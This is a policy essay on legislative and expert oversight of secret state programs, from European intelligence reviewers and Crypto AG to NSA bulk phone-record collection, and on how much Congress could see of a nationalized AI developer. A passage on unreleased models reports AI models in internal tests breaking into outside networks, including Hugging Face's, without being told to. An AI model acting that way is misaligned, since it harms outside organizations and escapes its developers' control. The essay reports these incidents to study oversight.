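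Bert Hubert, a software developer who held the TIB's technical seat, resigned over the plan in 2022 because he thought it would remove most of the technical judgment from the approval stage. His objection has some force, since a later order to stop cannot prevent damage done in the first hour. But continuous review probably works better for a system that changes after approval, such as an AI model that its developers retrain or give new tools.

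### Switzerland and Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to some 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan, according to TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm*. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought it. They rigged many of its exports to read customers' messages. The BND left at the end of 1993, and the CIA continued without it. Crypto AG is the closest known case to state ownership of an advanced technology company, although Switzerland, its host country, was never an owner.

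The Swiss parliament's overseer is the Control Delegation (GPDel), which has three members from each chamber. Its legal right to information is among the strongest anywhere, because the constitution does not let the government withhold information from it on grounds of secrecy. Its report *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) shows that this right was of little use while nobody told the delegation what to ask for.

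The first warning came in 1977, when a former head of research at Crypto told the federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it weaken machines meant for export. The police asked the army's signals office for help, but the office obtained a suitable machine from a neighboring country only in 1982. In 1983 it reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering.

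The allegations resurfaced after Iran jailed a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, for nine months on suspicion of spying. He came home in January 1993, lost his job and talked to the press. The police questioned him and 20 others in 1994 but could not establish who owned the company. The GPDel followed the investigation, and in May 1994 the police chief wrote to the delegation that the police had traced the ownership only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation backed by West German money. As far as the files show, the delegation noted the letter and asked no further questions.

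Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that the CIA and the BND owned Crypto, and it had set out to learn how to break the weakened machines itself. It told the police that it had no sign of foreign services behind the company and kept the truth from the defense minister, Kaspar Villiger. Within the service, only the chief and one or two others knew at any time. The Americans later agreed to share technical details, which the Swiss used to read foreign governments' messages.

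One member of parliament, Georg Stucky, may have known who owned Crypto. He sat on its board, and according to a leaked American intelligence history of the operation, the company's managers told him who the owners were in 1994, and he told Villiger. Stucky denied knowing. Villiger thought he had spoken to Stucky about the company but did not remember hearing about its ownership, and the GPDel could not settle the matter.

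| Who | When they learned that foreign intelligence controlled Crypto |
|---|---|
| Head of the foreign intelligence service | From autumn 1993 |
| Defense minister | August 2019 |
| Cabinet | November 2019 |
| GPDel | November 2019 |

Setting aside the disputed claim about Villiger, the responsible ministers and the delegation did not know about the operation for 26 years. The delegation came close to finding out in 2007, when it asked for a briefing on cryptology. A fact sheet explained that many manufacturers built in weaknesses for certain customers at the request of American and allied intelligence, and that countries such as Switzerland could benefit. It did not mention that one of those manufacturers was Swiss. A further hearing in 2009 dealt mostly with whether Switzerland's own machines were safe. If a member had asked which companies were involved, they might have uncovered the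 operation, or they might have received another evasive answer.

Even the intelligence service's own leaders failed to keep track of Crypto. In 2017 the service's director, Markus Seiler, refused to accept a written note about it. His successor, Jean-Philippe Gaudin, ordered a review in June 2019, shortly before the service learned that American and German journalists were investigating. He told the minister about Crypto that August, but she did not receive the review until February 2020. In November 2019 he told the delegation not to overrate the affair, which he described as Cold War history.

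The delegation did well once it knew. It opened a formal inspection in February 2020, demanded the files and questioned 32 current and former officials, including three former ministers. It also took on a retired federal judge whom the cabinet had hired but had not let see the most important records, which were in a former command bunker. Less than nine months after opening the inspection, it published 64 pages of findings and kept a longer account for itself and the cabinet.

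The GPDel found that the cooperation had been legal and had produced valuable intelligence, but that it was wrong to hide something so politically important from ministers. It said Switzerland shared responsibility for what Crypto did because the Swiss service had acted by agreement with the Americans. According to Swissinfo, the delegation also concluded that the long concealment revealed "shortcomings in the management and supervision" by the cabinet. The delegation called it luck that the main files had survived, since the intelligence service had destroyed other records as late as 2014.

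Since 2017 Switzerland has also had a full-time supervisory authority for its intelligence services, AB-ND, which audits technical systems directly. Its audit *Datenablage und -triage in der Kabelaufklärung* (2025) examined whether the military unit that intercepts cables was storing data it had no right to keep. An audit like this might well have come across the Crypto files, but only if the auditors had thought to look where they were kept.

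### Norway and Canada

Norway's parliament elects the seven members of the EOS Committee, who cannot be sitting members of parliament. Lawyers and technologists on its staff inspect the archives and computer systems of the intelligence and security services, sometimes without warning. The committee cannot give the services orders, but it reports publicly to parliament. In December 2019 it revealed that the domestic security service had unlawfully collected large amounts of data on Norwegians' air travel. A newer law also lets it ask a court to halt bulk interception of communications that cross the border and to have data deleted.

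Canada has both a committee of parliamentarians, set up in 2017, and an expert review agency, set up in 2019. As in Britain, the prime minister recommends the committee's members and can have secrets removed from its reports. The agency has wider access and can see almost everything except cabinet papers. In 2021 it reported on how the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's counterpart to the NSA, had revealed Canadians' identities to other departments. More than a quarter of the departments' requests it examined lacked sufficient justification. The agency has also complained that the establishment would not let it search the establishment's systems directly.

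The parliamentary committee has taken on broader questions than legality reviewers, who rarely judge whether a technical program works. In a 2022 report on how the government protects its own networks from cyberattack, the committee found that many federal organizations did not have to use the strongest defenses.

### What comparisons between countries find

| Body | Members | Can it stop an activity? | What its record shows |
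|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: Independent Control Council | Six with senior judicial experience, elected by the parliamentary panel | Yes, by refusing approval | Few rules on metadata for it to enforce in its first years |
| Netherlands: TIB | Three, at least two of them former judges | Yes, by refusing approval | Rejected early requests to tap cables |
| Netherlands: CTIVD | Independent experts | Since 2024, in some investigations | Found that services had kept bulk data unlawfully |
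| Switzerland: GPDel | Six legislators | No | Missed Crypto for 26 years, then documented it in nine months |
| Norway: EOS Committee | Seven, elected by parliament | Not by itself | Exposed unlawful collection of travel data |
| Canada: review agency | Up to seven, appointed on the prime minister's advice | No | Found weakly justified disclosures of identities |

The broadest comparison is *Surveillance by intelligence services* (2017), for which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights surveyed the law in every member state and interviewed more than 70 officials, overseers and others in seven of them. The agency found that a little over half of the member states had specialist expert bodies. Interviewees often said that overseers lacked technical knowledge, even where they had a legal right to see everything. The agency recommended hiring technical staff, giving overseers the power to make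 binding decisions, and publishing more. In a 2011 study for the European Parliament, Aidan Wills and Mathias Vermeulen put more weight on access and argued that overseers, not the intelligence services, should decide which information is relevant.

Neither study measured whether one design catches more wrongdoing than another, and it is hard to see how anyone could. A body that reports many violations may be good at finding them, or the services it oversees may commit more of them. The countries also differ in size. An inspector in Oslo can get to know most of a small service's systems, which nobody could do at the NSA.

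The experts' strength also depends on having a precise law to apply. A request to tap a cable specifies a purpose, a method and a period, which a judge can compare with the statute. No similar statute limits how capable a secret AI model may become or specifies how much testing it needs before an agency uses it. The German and Dutch judges could fairly say that such decisions were not theirs to make. Until a legislature writes such rules, an expert body could check what an AI program does with people's data, but ministers and the legislators who approve their budgets would still decide whether to build the system and whether to keep building it.

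## Can oversight conducted in secret deliver democratic accountability?

Expert reviewers like the Dutch and German judges can catch unlawful surveillance, but voters do not choose them. Democratic control of a secret program still depends on voters holding legislators to account and legislators holding agencies to account. If legislators oversee agencies in secret, voters cannot tell diligent overseers from negligent ones, so they cannot reward or punish them accordingly.

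Senator John Stennis of Mississippi, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, ran little risk by neglecting oversight of the CIA. *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (Johnson, 2003) reports that when the agency's director, James Schlesinger, tried to give him a full account of its operations abroad in 1973, Stennis replied, "No, no, my boy, don't tell me." Mississippi re-elected him in 1976 and 1982. Senator Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia objected in writing to the NSA's surveillance, but he kept his copy in a sealed envelope for more than two years. During that time his voters, like Stennis's, did not know how their senator was handling oversight.

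Better information might not have changed many votes. Zegart notes that voters ranked foreign policy last among their concerns in the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections. After the 9/11 Commission reported, the public pushed hard for changes in the executive branch but showed much less interest in reforming Congress, according to Simon (2013). Still, Congress has not made it easy for voters to take an interest. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* (2013) describes how the committee stopped its former general counsel, Vicki Divoll, from speaking on the record to reporters from a news site who wanted to explain how secret oversight differs from public oversight.

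### Police patrols and fire alarms

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz contrasted "fire alarm" oversight, which relies on complaints from outsiders, with "police patrol" oversight, in which Congress, on its own initiative, examines a sample of an agency's work. Fire alarm oversight requires Congress to set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress.

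McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms to patrols. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time examining agencies that are doing nothing wrong, and few voters are grateful for it. With a fire alarm, the people harmed look for the problems using their own time and money, and the legislator who responds gets the credit. A Congress that looks idle may therefore be supervising its agencies quite well.

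But somebody outside the agency has to notice the harm, work out who caused it, find evidence and be free to speak. Classification makes every step harder. People don't notice when the NSA copies their telephone records, and those who suspect it usually can't prove it. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance law by five votes to four, because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not show that the government was intercepting their communications. Contractors often know what a program does, but they depend on the agency for business and can go to prison for talking.

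Committees that oversee secret agencies therefore have to look for problems themselves. Johnson cites research by the political scientist Joel Aberbach showing that congressional committees supervised domestic agencies more actively from the 1970s onward. The intelligence committees' staff also look for problems when they review budgets or watch video of drone strikes. But about 80 people can check only a little of what 18 organizations do, and a member who finds something wrong cannot easily alert the public. The most prominent warnings have come from newspapers. Press reports in 1974 prompted the Church Committee, which found that many abuses ended only because of exposure or the threat of it.

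### Public rules for keeping secrets

In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson starts from the fact that some policies would fail if the government announced them. Citizens can't approve such a policy in advance, because debating it publicly would make it fail. Thompson argues that for the government to remain accountable, the public must be able to debate the decision to keep something secret, even if it can't debate the secret itself. For example, citizens can debate whether the police should use unmarked cars without knowing where the cars are.

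This would let voters judge the general rules for a secret program and rely on their representatives to enforce them. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy*, a later article that revisits Thompson's defense, ties the problem to the idea that a government's authority does not depend on the content of each decision. That idea might explain why citizens should accept a lawful secret policy, but it would not help them find out whether the policy was good.

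Thompson's test also requires citizens to know roughly what kinds of secret exist. The legal scholar David Pozen takes up this problem in *Deep Secrecy* (2010), building on work by the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. A secret is shallow if outsiders know that the government is withholding something, and deep if they don't know there is anything to ask about. If an agency admits that it holds photographs of prisoner abuse but won't release them, people can sue, protest or vote accordingly, but they can do none of this if nobody outside the agency suspects that the photographs exist.

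Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. On this view, the variety of people who know can matter more than the number. A handful of Justice Department lawyers might stop an illegal plot that hundreds of CIA officers would have carried out. Informing Congress is especially valuable because its members have their own power and their own voters.

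He thinks democracies can justify shallow secrets, because people can vote for a system of secrecy and review the results later. He sees no such defense for deep secrets, because voters cannot agree to something they will never be able to learn about. His main remedy is for agencies to publish their general choices and the legal authority they rely on, while protecting details such as names and targets.

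Pozen admits that whether a secret is deep or shallow depends on how broadly one describes it. The public knows that the NSA intercepts communications, so none of its programs is a deep secret when described that broadly. Shallow secrets can also do harm, and Condon, another legal scholar, argues that theorists have paid too little attention to those that hide illegal conduct. The NSA's collection of telephone records is an example of both problems.

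### A secret reading of a public law

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the September 11 attacks, let the FBI ask the surveillance court for orders to obtain business records and other "tangible things". From 2006, the FBI had to show reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant to an authorized investigation. Most readers of the law would have imagined agents collecting records such as a suspect's car rental contract.

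That same year the court accepted a far broader reading. The government argued that terrorists' calls were among everyone else's, and that analysts needed the whole collection to find the connections between them. On this theory nearly every telephone record in the country was relevant. The court ordered telephone companies to send the NSA daily records of their customers' calls, including the numbers, time and length of each call but not their content. It renewed the orders roughly every 90 days, and until 2013 it issued no opinion explaining how the law allowed this.

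The public had some indication that the database existed. In May 2006 *USA Today* reported that the NSA was collecting the call records of tens of millions of Americans, though two of the companies it named denied taking part. But the government's interpretation of Section 215 was secret, and nobody could have learned from the statute's public text that the government was using it to collect these records.

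Congress had to keep renewing Section 215 to stop it from expiring. In December 2009 the executive branch gave the intelligence committees a five-page paper about the program and encouraged them to show it to every member of Congress. Members could read it in a secure room for a limited time. They could take notes but had to leave them behind, and they could not bring their own staff or discuss the program with them afterward. Both committees made the paper available before Congress renewed the law in February 2010.

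Before the next renewal, in May 2011, the executive branch supplied an updated paper. The Senate committee again offered it to all senators, but the House committee did not share it with other representatives. Many representatives first elected in November 2010 therefore voted without having had the chance to read either version, although officials offered briefings.

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought the government was misreading the Patriot Act but could not reveal its interpretation. On May 26, 2011, he told the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they discovered how their government had secretly interpreted the law. Senator Mark Udall of Colorado gave similar warnings. The warnings told the public that a secret interpretation existed, and a few reporters and civil liberties groups tried to find out more. But a vague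 warning is hard for voters to act on. The Senate renewed the law on the day of Wyden's speech by 72 votes to 23.

On March 12, 2013, Wyden tried again at a public hearing. He asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper answered, then added, "Not wittingly." Wyden's office had sent the question the day before and afterward offered him a chance to correct his answer, which he did not take. Other committee members had received briefings on the program and also let the answer stand in public.

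Clapper later called his answer the "least untruthful" one he could give, then wrote to the committee that it had been "clearly erroneous" because he had been thinking of something else. Prosecutors never charged him. A commentary from the think tank AEI calls the answer a "usurpation" because it kept power from the representatives the public had given it to. Wyden already knew the truth, so Clapper mainly misled the public and the members who had not read the papers.

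On June 5, 2013, *The Guardian* published a leaked court order to a Verizon subsidiary, the first of Edward Snowden's disclosures. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could now show that the phone-records program affected it, and it sued within a week. *Wake-Up Call* (2015), a bulletin from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that a federal appeals court ruled on May 7, 2015, that Section 215 of the Patriot Act had never authorized the program.

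Congress passed the USA Freedom Act on June 2, 2015. The act ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records that November and left the records with the telephone companies, which had to search them for specific numbers when the surveillance court approved. It also required the government to publish the court's important legal opinions as far as possible. The NSA abandoned the new system in 2019, after technical problems had led it to delete years of records.

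### Did Congress know and approve?

The government argued that Congress had approved the program by renewing the law twice. Courts often presume that when Congress re-enacts a statute unchanged, it accepts how judges and agencies have interpreted it. The intelligence and judiciary committees had received briefings, the first court order and the government's application. The paper for other members disclosed that the orders covered "substantially all of the telephone calls handled by the companies", including calls within the United States. Members who read that sentence knew the most important fact about the program, and those who never went to the secure room had chosen not to. A federal trial judge and the surveillance court both accepted a version of this argument.

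The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), a federal watchdog, rejected it. The paper contained no legal analysis, so members could not tell how the program fitted the words of Section 215. It also left out facts that made the program look worse, such as that one search let analysts see the full calling records of everyone within two steps of a suspect's number, generally thousands of people. The paper mentioned technical compliance problems but not the surveillance court's 2009 finding that the NSA's systems "were never adequately designed to comply" with the court's rules. Since there was no court opinion before 2013, Congress could hardly have adopted the court's reasoning.

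In *ACLU v. Clapper*, the Second Circuit held that Congress could not reasonably be said to have ratified a program that many of its members and the public knew nothing about. The judges expected such a large change to follow substantial debate and be stated in unmistakable language.

The government's defense is more convincing about what some members knew than about democratic consent. Even if all 535 members had read the paper, understood it and enthusiastically voted for renewal, voters could not have judged them for it. In 2011 anyone could look up how a senator had voted on Section 215, but not what the vote had approved. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board also wrote that the government's theory would undermine the public's ability to hold representatives "accountable for their legislative choices".

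In July 2013, after the leak, the House came within 12 votes of cutting off money for the bulk collection program. The Congressional Research Service's *The Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection* noted in 2015 that renewing the law unchanged could now count as genuine ratification, because so much had become public. Judge Robert Sack pointed out in a separate opinion that Congress could still overrule the court by passing a clear statute, but Congress decided not to authorize bulk collection openly.

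Publicity gave voters the means to judge their senators' oversight, but many had other priorities in the elections that followed. Udall, whose public warnings had proved right, lost his seat in 2014 after a campaign that was mostly about other issues.

### Why members rarely reveal secrets

Wyden could have described the program on the Senate floor in 2011 without risking prison. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in either chamber. In June 1971, Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska used this protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. In 1972, the Supreme Court held that the clause covered Gravel and his aides at the hearing, but not his arrangement with a private publisher to print the papers.

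A member's own chamber can still punish a disclosure. The Senate can remove a senator from the intelligence committee, censure them or, with a two-thirds vote, expel them. Representatives must also swear an oath not to disclose classified information before they can see it. Punishment has been rare, partly because members seldom test the rules. The more likely consequence is that agencies and colleagues stop trusting the member, who then learns less and has less influence. In December 2014 Senator Mark Udall described parts of the CIA's still classified Panetta review in a floor speech, but by then he had lost reelection and had only weeks left in office.

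Members also have legitimate reasons not to disclose classified information on their own. A single senator may misjudge what an enemy could learn from a disclosure, and one state's voters did not elect that senator to overrule the president and the other 99 senators. But someone has to decide whether to disclose, and the Senate wrote a procedure for deciding collectively.

The 1976 resolution that created the Senate Intelligence Committee lets it vote to release classified information if it decides that disclosure would serve the public interest. The committee must notify the president, who has five days to object. The president must object personally and in writing, and must certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs the public interest in disclosure. If the president objects, the committee can refer the matter to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and makes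 the final decision.

In principle, this power lets elected legislators overrule a president on secrecy, but the Senate is not known to have ever used it that way. A member has to persuade a majority of a committee that may have approved the program. Wyden would almost certainly have failed in 2011, when the committee's leaders supported bulk collection. The House has a similar procedure, which its intelligence committee used in early 2018 to release a Republican memo accusing the FBI of misusing surveillance against a former Trump campaign adviser. President Trump wanted the memo published, so the case does not show what happens when a president objects.

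### Inspectors, whistleblowers and a privacy board

If outsiders can't expose problems in a classified program and members of Congress won't, people inside the executive branch might. Inspectors general have the best access. Most large agencies have one, with a staff of auditors and investigators, and the law requires them to report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. A joint report by several inspectors general in 2009 remains one of the best accounts of the NSA's warrantless surveillance. But the NSA's inspector general did not learn about that program until August 2002, ten months after it began. The heads of the CIA and the Pentagon can also stop some investigations on national security grounds, though they must tell Congress when they do.

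Inspectors general depend on the president too. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including those at the Defense and Energy Departments, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. An inspector who expects to be fired over an unwelcome report may still write it, but it would be unwise to design oversight that relies on inspectors taking that risk.

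A 1998 law set up a channel for intelligence employees to complain to Congress. An employee with an "urgent concern" takes it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency's head then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the employee can approach the committees directly, but has to follow the agency head's instructions on how to do so securely.

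The channel is least reliable when the complaint concerns powerful people. In 2019 an inspector general judged that a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president was credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence at first withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice. Congress received the complaint within two weeks after the House Intelligence chairman made the dispute public. In February 2026 the press reported another long delay, involving a complaint that an employee had filed in May 2025 about the director, Tulsi Gabbard. Her office and the employee's lawyer disagreed about why it had taken so long to reach Congress.

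Employees also have reason to fear retaliation. In 2002 several former NSA officials and a House committee aide complained to the Pentagon's inspector general that the agency was wasting money on a data system called Trailblazer. Auditors largely agreed. The FBI later searched the complainants' homes while looking for the source of an unrelated leak. Thomas Drake, an NSA executive who had helped the auditors, faced charges that could have put him in prison for decades. Prosecutors dropped those charges in 2011, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor. Contractors such as Snowden had even weaker protection against reprisal until Congress strengthened it in 2018.

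The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, can explain a secret program to the public with official authority, which neither an inspector nor a whistleblower can easily do. beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report on NSA Massive Metadata* (2014) describes its five members, a full-time chair and four part-timers, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The board's report on telephone records was thorough and very critical, and a majority of members recommended ending the program.

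But the board investigated the program only in 2013, after the leak, when 13 senators asked for an unclassified report so that the public and Congress could have a "long overdue debate", according to Free Government Information (2014). It had no members at either renewal, because presidents and the Senate had left every seat empty from 2008 to 2012. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, which left one member, too few for the board to open new investigations or issue reports in its own name. Two of the dismissed members sued and won in May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling that summer.

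### Leaks and later disclosure

The political theorist Rahul Sagar expects all arrangements for secret oversight to disappoint. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), he argues that the legislators and judges the public relies on to check state secrecy lack both the information and the ability to judge what harm a disclosure would cause, so they tend to defer to the executive. He also defends the president's right to withhold some secrets from Congress, since a leak can get people killed.

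Sagar considers two remedies. The first is to let a small group in Congress see everything. According to the Claremont Review of Books, he argues that the public would come to suspect this group too, because it could not see what the group did with its knowledge. The second is to have an independent court or expert panel decide what the president must share. Sagar doubts that outsiders would understand the politics well enough to tell a cover-up from delicate diplomacy. He adds that they would weigh security against openness according to their own values, and that political factions would try to capture the panel. Because the panel would have to work in secret, citizens could not know whether a faction had succeeded. He cites the surveillance court, whose legitimacy people began to question as soon as they learned what it had approved.

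This is a strong objection to trusting any single secret body, but a weaker one to trusting several with different interests. A committee with members from two hostile parties is harder to capture than a panel of three, and when a court publishes its legal reasoning, outsiders can check it. Pozen also partly defends the surveillance court. It approves nearly every request, but it often makes officials change them first, and officials who expect its questions may prepare their requests more carefully.

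With official checks in doubt, Sagar turns to leaks. Noden (2016), in *Politics*, reports that Sagar sets three threshold conditions for a justified leak. Broadly, the disclosure must reveal real wrongdoing, rest on clear evidence and not cause disproportionate harm to public safety. Snowden's leak of the telephone records order probably meets them, given the appeals court's later decision. Many of the other documents he took concerned ordinary spying on foreign countries, and the case for disclosing those is much weaker.

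Leaks are a flawed means of accountability. Nobody elects the leaker or the newspaper's editor, and officials who leak often do it to win an argument inside the government. Pozen calls leaks too unreliable, partial and belated to replace rules that require disclosure. Yet Snowden's leak achieved what seven years of briefings, reviews and hints had not. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, credits it with prompting legal reform and pushing the Obama administration toward more openness, though the center adds that too much remained secret.

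The political scientist Michael Colaresi is more hopeful about official disclosure. In *Democracy Declassified* (2014), he argues that a democracy can keep secrets without losing public trust if its institutions can expose abuses afterward. The prospect of exposure gives leaders a reason to avoid abuses, and citizens who know this have more reason to accept secrecy in the meantime. He compared democracies by the strength of their freedom of information laws, their legislatures' investigative powers and their press freedom. Those with stronger oversight tended to do better in international disputes, which suggests that accountability need not weaken a country.

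His evidence counters the claim that oversight must harm security, but it does less to show that voters gain control. Countries with strong oversight differ from others in many ways that might also help them in a dispute, and a country can succeed abroad while its voters do not know what its agencies do at home.

The timing of disclosure is the larger problem. American agencies must normally declassify records after 25 years, with many exceptions, while House members face election every two years. The public learned about the NSA's interception of telegrams after 30 years, when most of the officials and legislators who might have answered for it had retired or died. Even the secret interpretation of Section 215 lasted through four congressional elections before it was leaked. Voters can hold the people responsible to account only if disclosure comes while those people still want to be re-elected.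 The USA Freedom Act's rule on publishing court opinions is a step toward earlier disclosure, but it sets no deadline, and the government can release a summary instead if it decides that publishing the opinion would endanger national security.

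## Would a legislature see more of a nationalized AI developer than of a private one?

A few members of Congress would probably see more of a nationalized AI developer than anyone in Congress can see of OpenAI or Anthropic today, but most members and voters would see less. Private developers keep a great deal secret, but reporters, former employees and people harmed by the companies can talk about the companies without risking prison, and any of the 535 members can use what those people say. A classified program would have to disclose its secrets only to a few committees, and most other sources would stop talking.

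### What private developers keep to themselves

When a company releases a major new model, it usually publishes a report on the tests it ran beforehand. It rarely reveals how large the model is, what it cost to train or what data went into it. It also guards the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report certain serious incidents to the state's emergency services office and regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Companies can black out trade secrets and security details but must keep the full text for five years. The state can pass incident reports to the federal government but doesn't have to tell Congress.

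OpenAI wants Congress to replace such state laws with a similar federal one. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that under this proposal a company would write its own safety plan, report on its own compliance and decide what to redact, using categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything". An outside auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its plan, but not whether its report was complete.

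Outsiders know least about models that a company uses but has not released. In July 2026 an OpenAI model in an internal test broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had gained access to systems at three outside organizations. Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, raised this in a letter to the Treasury, reproduced in *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026). He noted that OpenAI did not realize its model was responsible until several days after Hugging Face detected the intrusion. OpenAI therefore could not have told Congress promptly about its model's role.

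Congress can demand information that companies don't publish, such as internal test results. A company that defies a committee's subpoena risks prosecution for contempt, even if the results are trade secrets. Government officials who refuse are less likely to be prosecuted, because the Justice Department normally declines to prosecute them for withholding documents over which the president has claimed executive privilege. In either case, a subpoena needs the support of the committee's chair or majority. Democrats were in the minority in both chambers in 2026, so they mostly wrote letters, which companies and officials could ignore.

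Lawsuits and former employees reveal some of what private developers don't disclose. In Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, the court released testimony in which a cofounder, Ilya Sutskever, described a 52-page memo he had written for board members about the chief executive's conduct. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly demanded the right to warn about risks. Until shortly before then, OpenAI had pressed departing staff to promise not to criticize it, so people who speak out do face consequences. In a lawsuit over a classified program, however, the government can ask the court to exclude evidence that contains state secrets, which often ends the case.

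### The comparison, item by item

The last column assumes that officials obey the notice laws.

| What a legislator wants to know | Private developer, December 2026 | Classified state program |
|---|---|---|
| Is a large training run under way? | Only if the company announces it or someone leaks it | Notice to committees when the program starts, but not before each run |
| What can unreleased models do? | Little beyond what the company volunteers | Full results for committees that ask, nothing for other members |
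| How did safety tests go? | Reports that the company edits, and some outside tests | Complete test logs for committees that ask, and outside tests only with permission |
| What has gone wrong? | Company statements, victims, the press, and some reports to California | Written reports of significant failures from an intelligence agency, but no similar duty in the Pentagon's special access law |
| What does it cost? | Audited totals, if the company's shares trade publicly | Detailed yearly requests for committees, and at most a combined total for everyone else |
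| How does the government use it? | Unclassified contracts, public disputes and leaks | Briefings for some committees, and leaks |

Nationalization would give committee members the most new information about tests and costs, if they had staff who could read the test logs. They could also refuse the developer's budget requests, whereas a legislator who dislikes what Anthropic spends on a model can only object.

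Legislators could easily learn less about incidents at a nationalized developer than at a private one. If a secret government model broke into Hugging Face, the company could still complain, but it might never learn who was responsible, and officials could classify that information.

### When the government began testing models

The government's first steps into frontier AI in 2026 give some idea of how it would behave as an owner. On June 2 President Trump signed an order on testing private models before their release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the NSA's director use a classified test to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other partners get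 them. The order does not require anyone to report the results to Congress.

Officials finished the rules for this arrangement by their August deadline but kept them private, although the order had not classified them. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House would not say what the rules contained or who had seen them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country "can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). In a letter published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, a coalition argued that legislators needed full access to the rules while writing laws on the same subject.

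Some AI testing also became less public. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, had been publishing its evaluations of AI models. A week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports while they put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again as far as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part in the new program (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

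On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a security concern that it did not disclose. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The two sides negotiated in private, and the department lifted the last restrictions on June 30.

Five Democratic senators asked about this in an August 3 letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). They wanted to know, among other things, which officials make such decisions and under what law, and they insisted that the executive keep Congress "fully apprised". The signers included Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Kirsten Gillibrand, who sat on both Intelligence and Armed Services. These two may have known more from secret briefings than they could reveal,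 but they would hardly have asked such basic questions in public if the administration had already answered them. In September the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, was still asking for a classified briefing for all senators on how the administration tested models, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026).

The speed of this episode would be a problem for any overseer. The senators wrote nearly five weeks after the restrictions had ended and gave officials another 30 days to reply. Civilian use helped them, because nobody could hide that two widely used models had stopped working. The public noticed this at once but wasn't shown the reasons for the decision.

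When the government became more involved with these companies, the public and most of Congress got less information from its testing than before. The intelligence committees can ask the NSA for its test results, since the agency has to keep them informed. None of this involvement was nationalization, and another administration might be more open.

### AI that agencies already use

The armed forces and intelligence agencies already use private companies' models for secret work. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon made agreements with eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks.

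The public record contains little about what the defense and intelligence committees know of this work. Civilian agencies publish yearly lists of how they use AI, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon's inventory of 685 AI projects left out the classified ones.

Legislators learned a good deal from a dispute between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic. Early in 2026 the company wanted its contract to rule out using its models for fully autonomous weapons or bulk surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. By September officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

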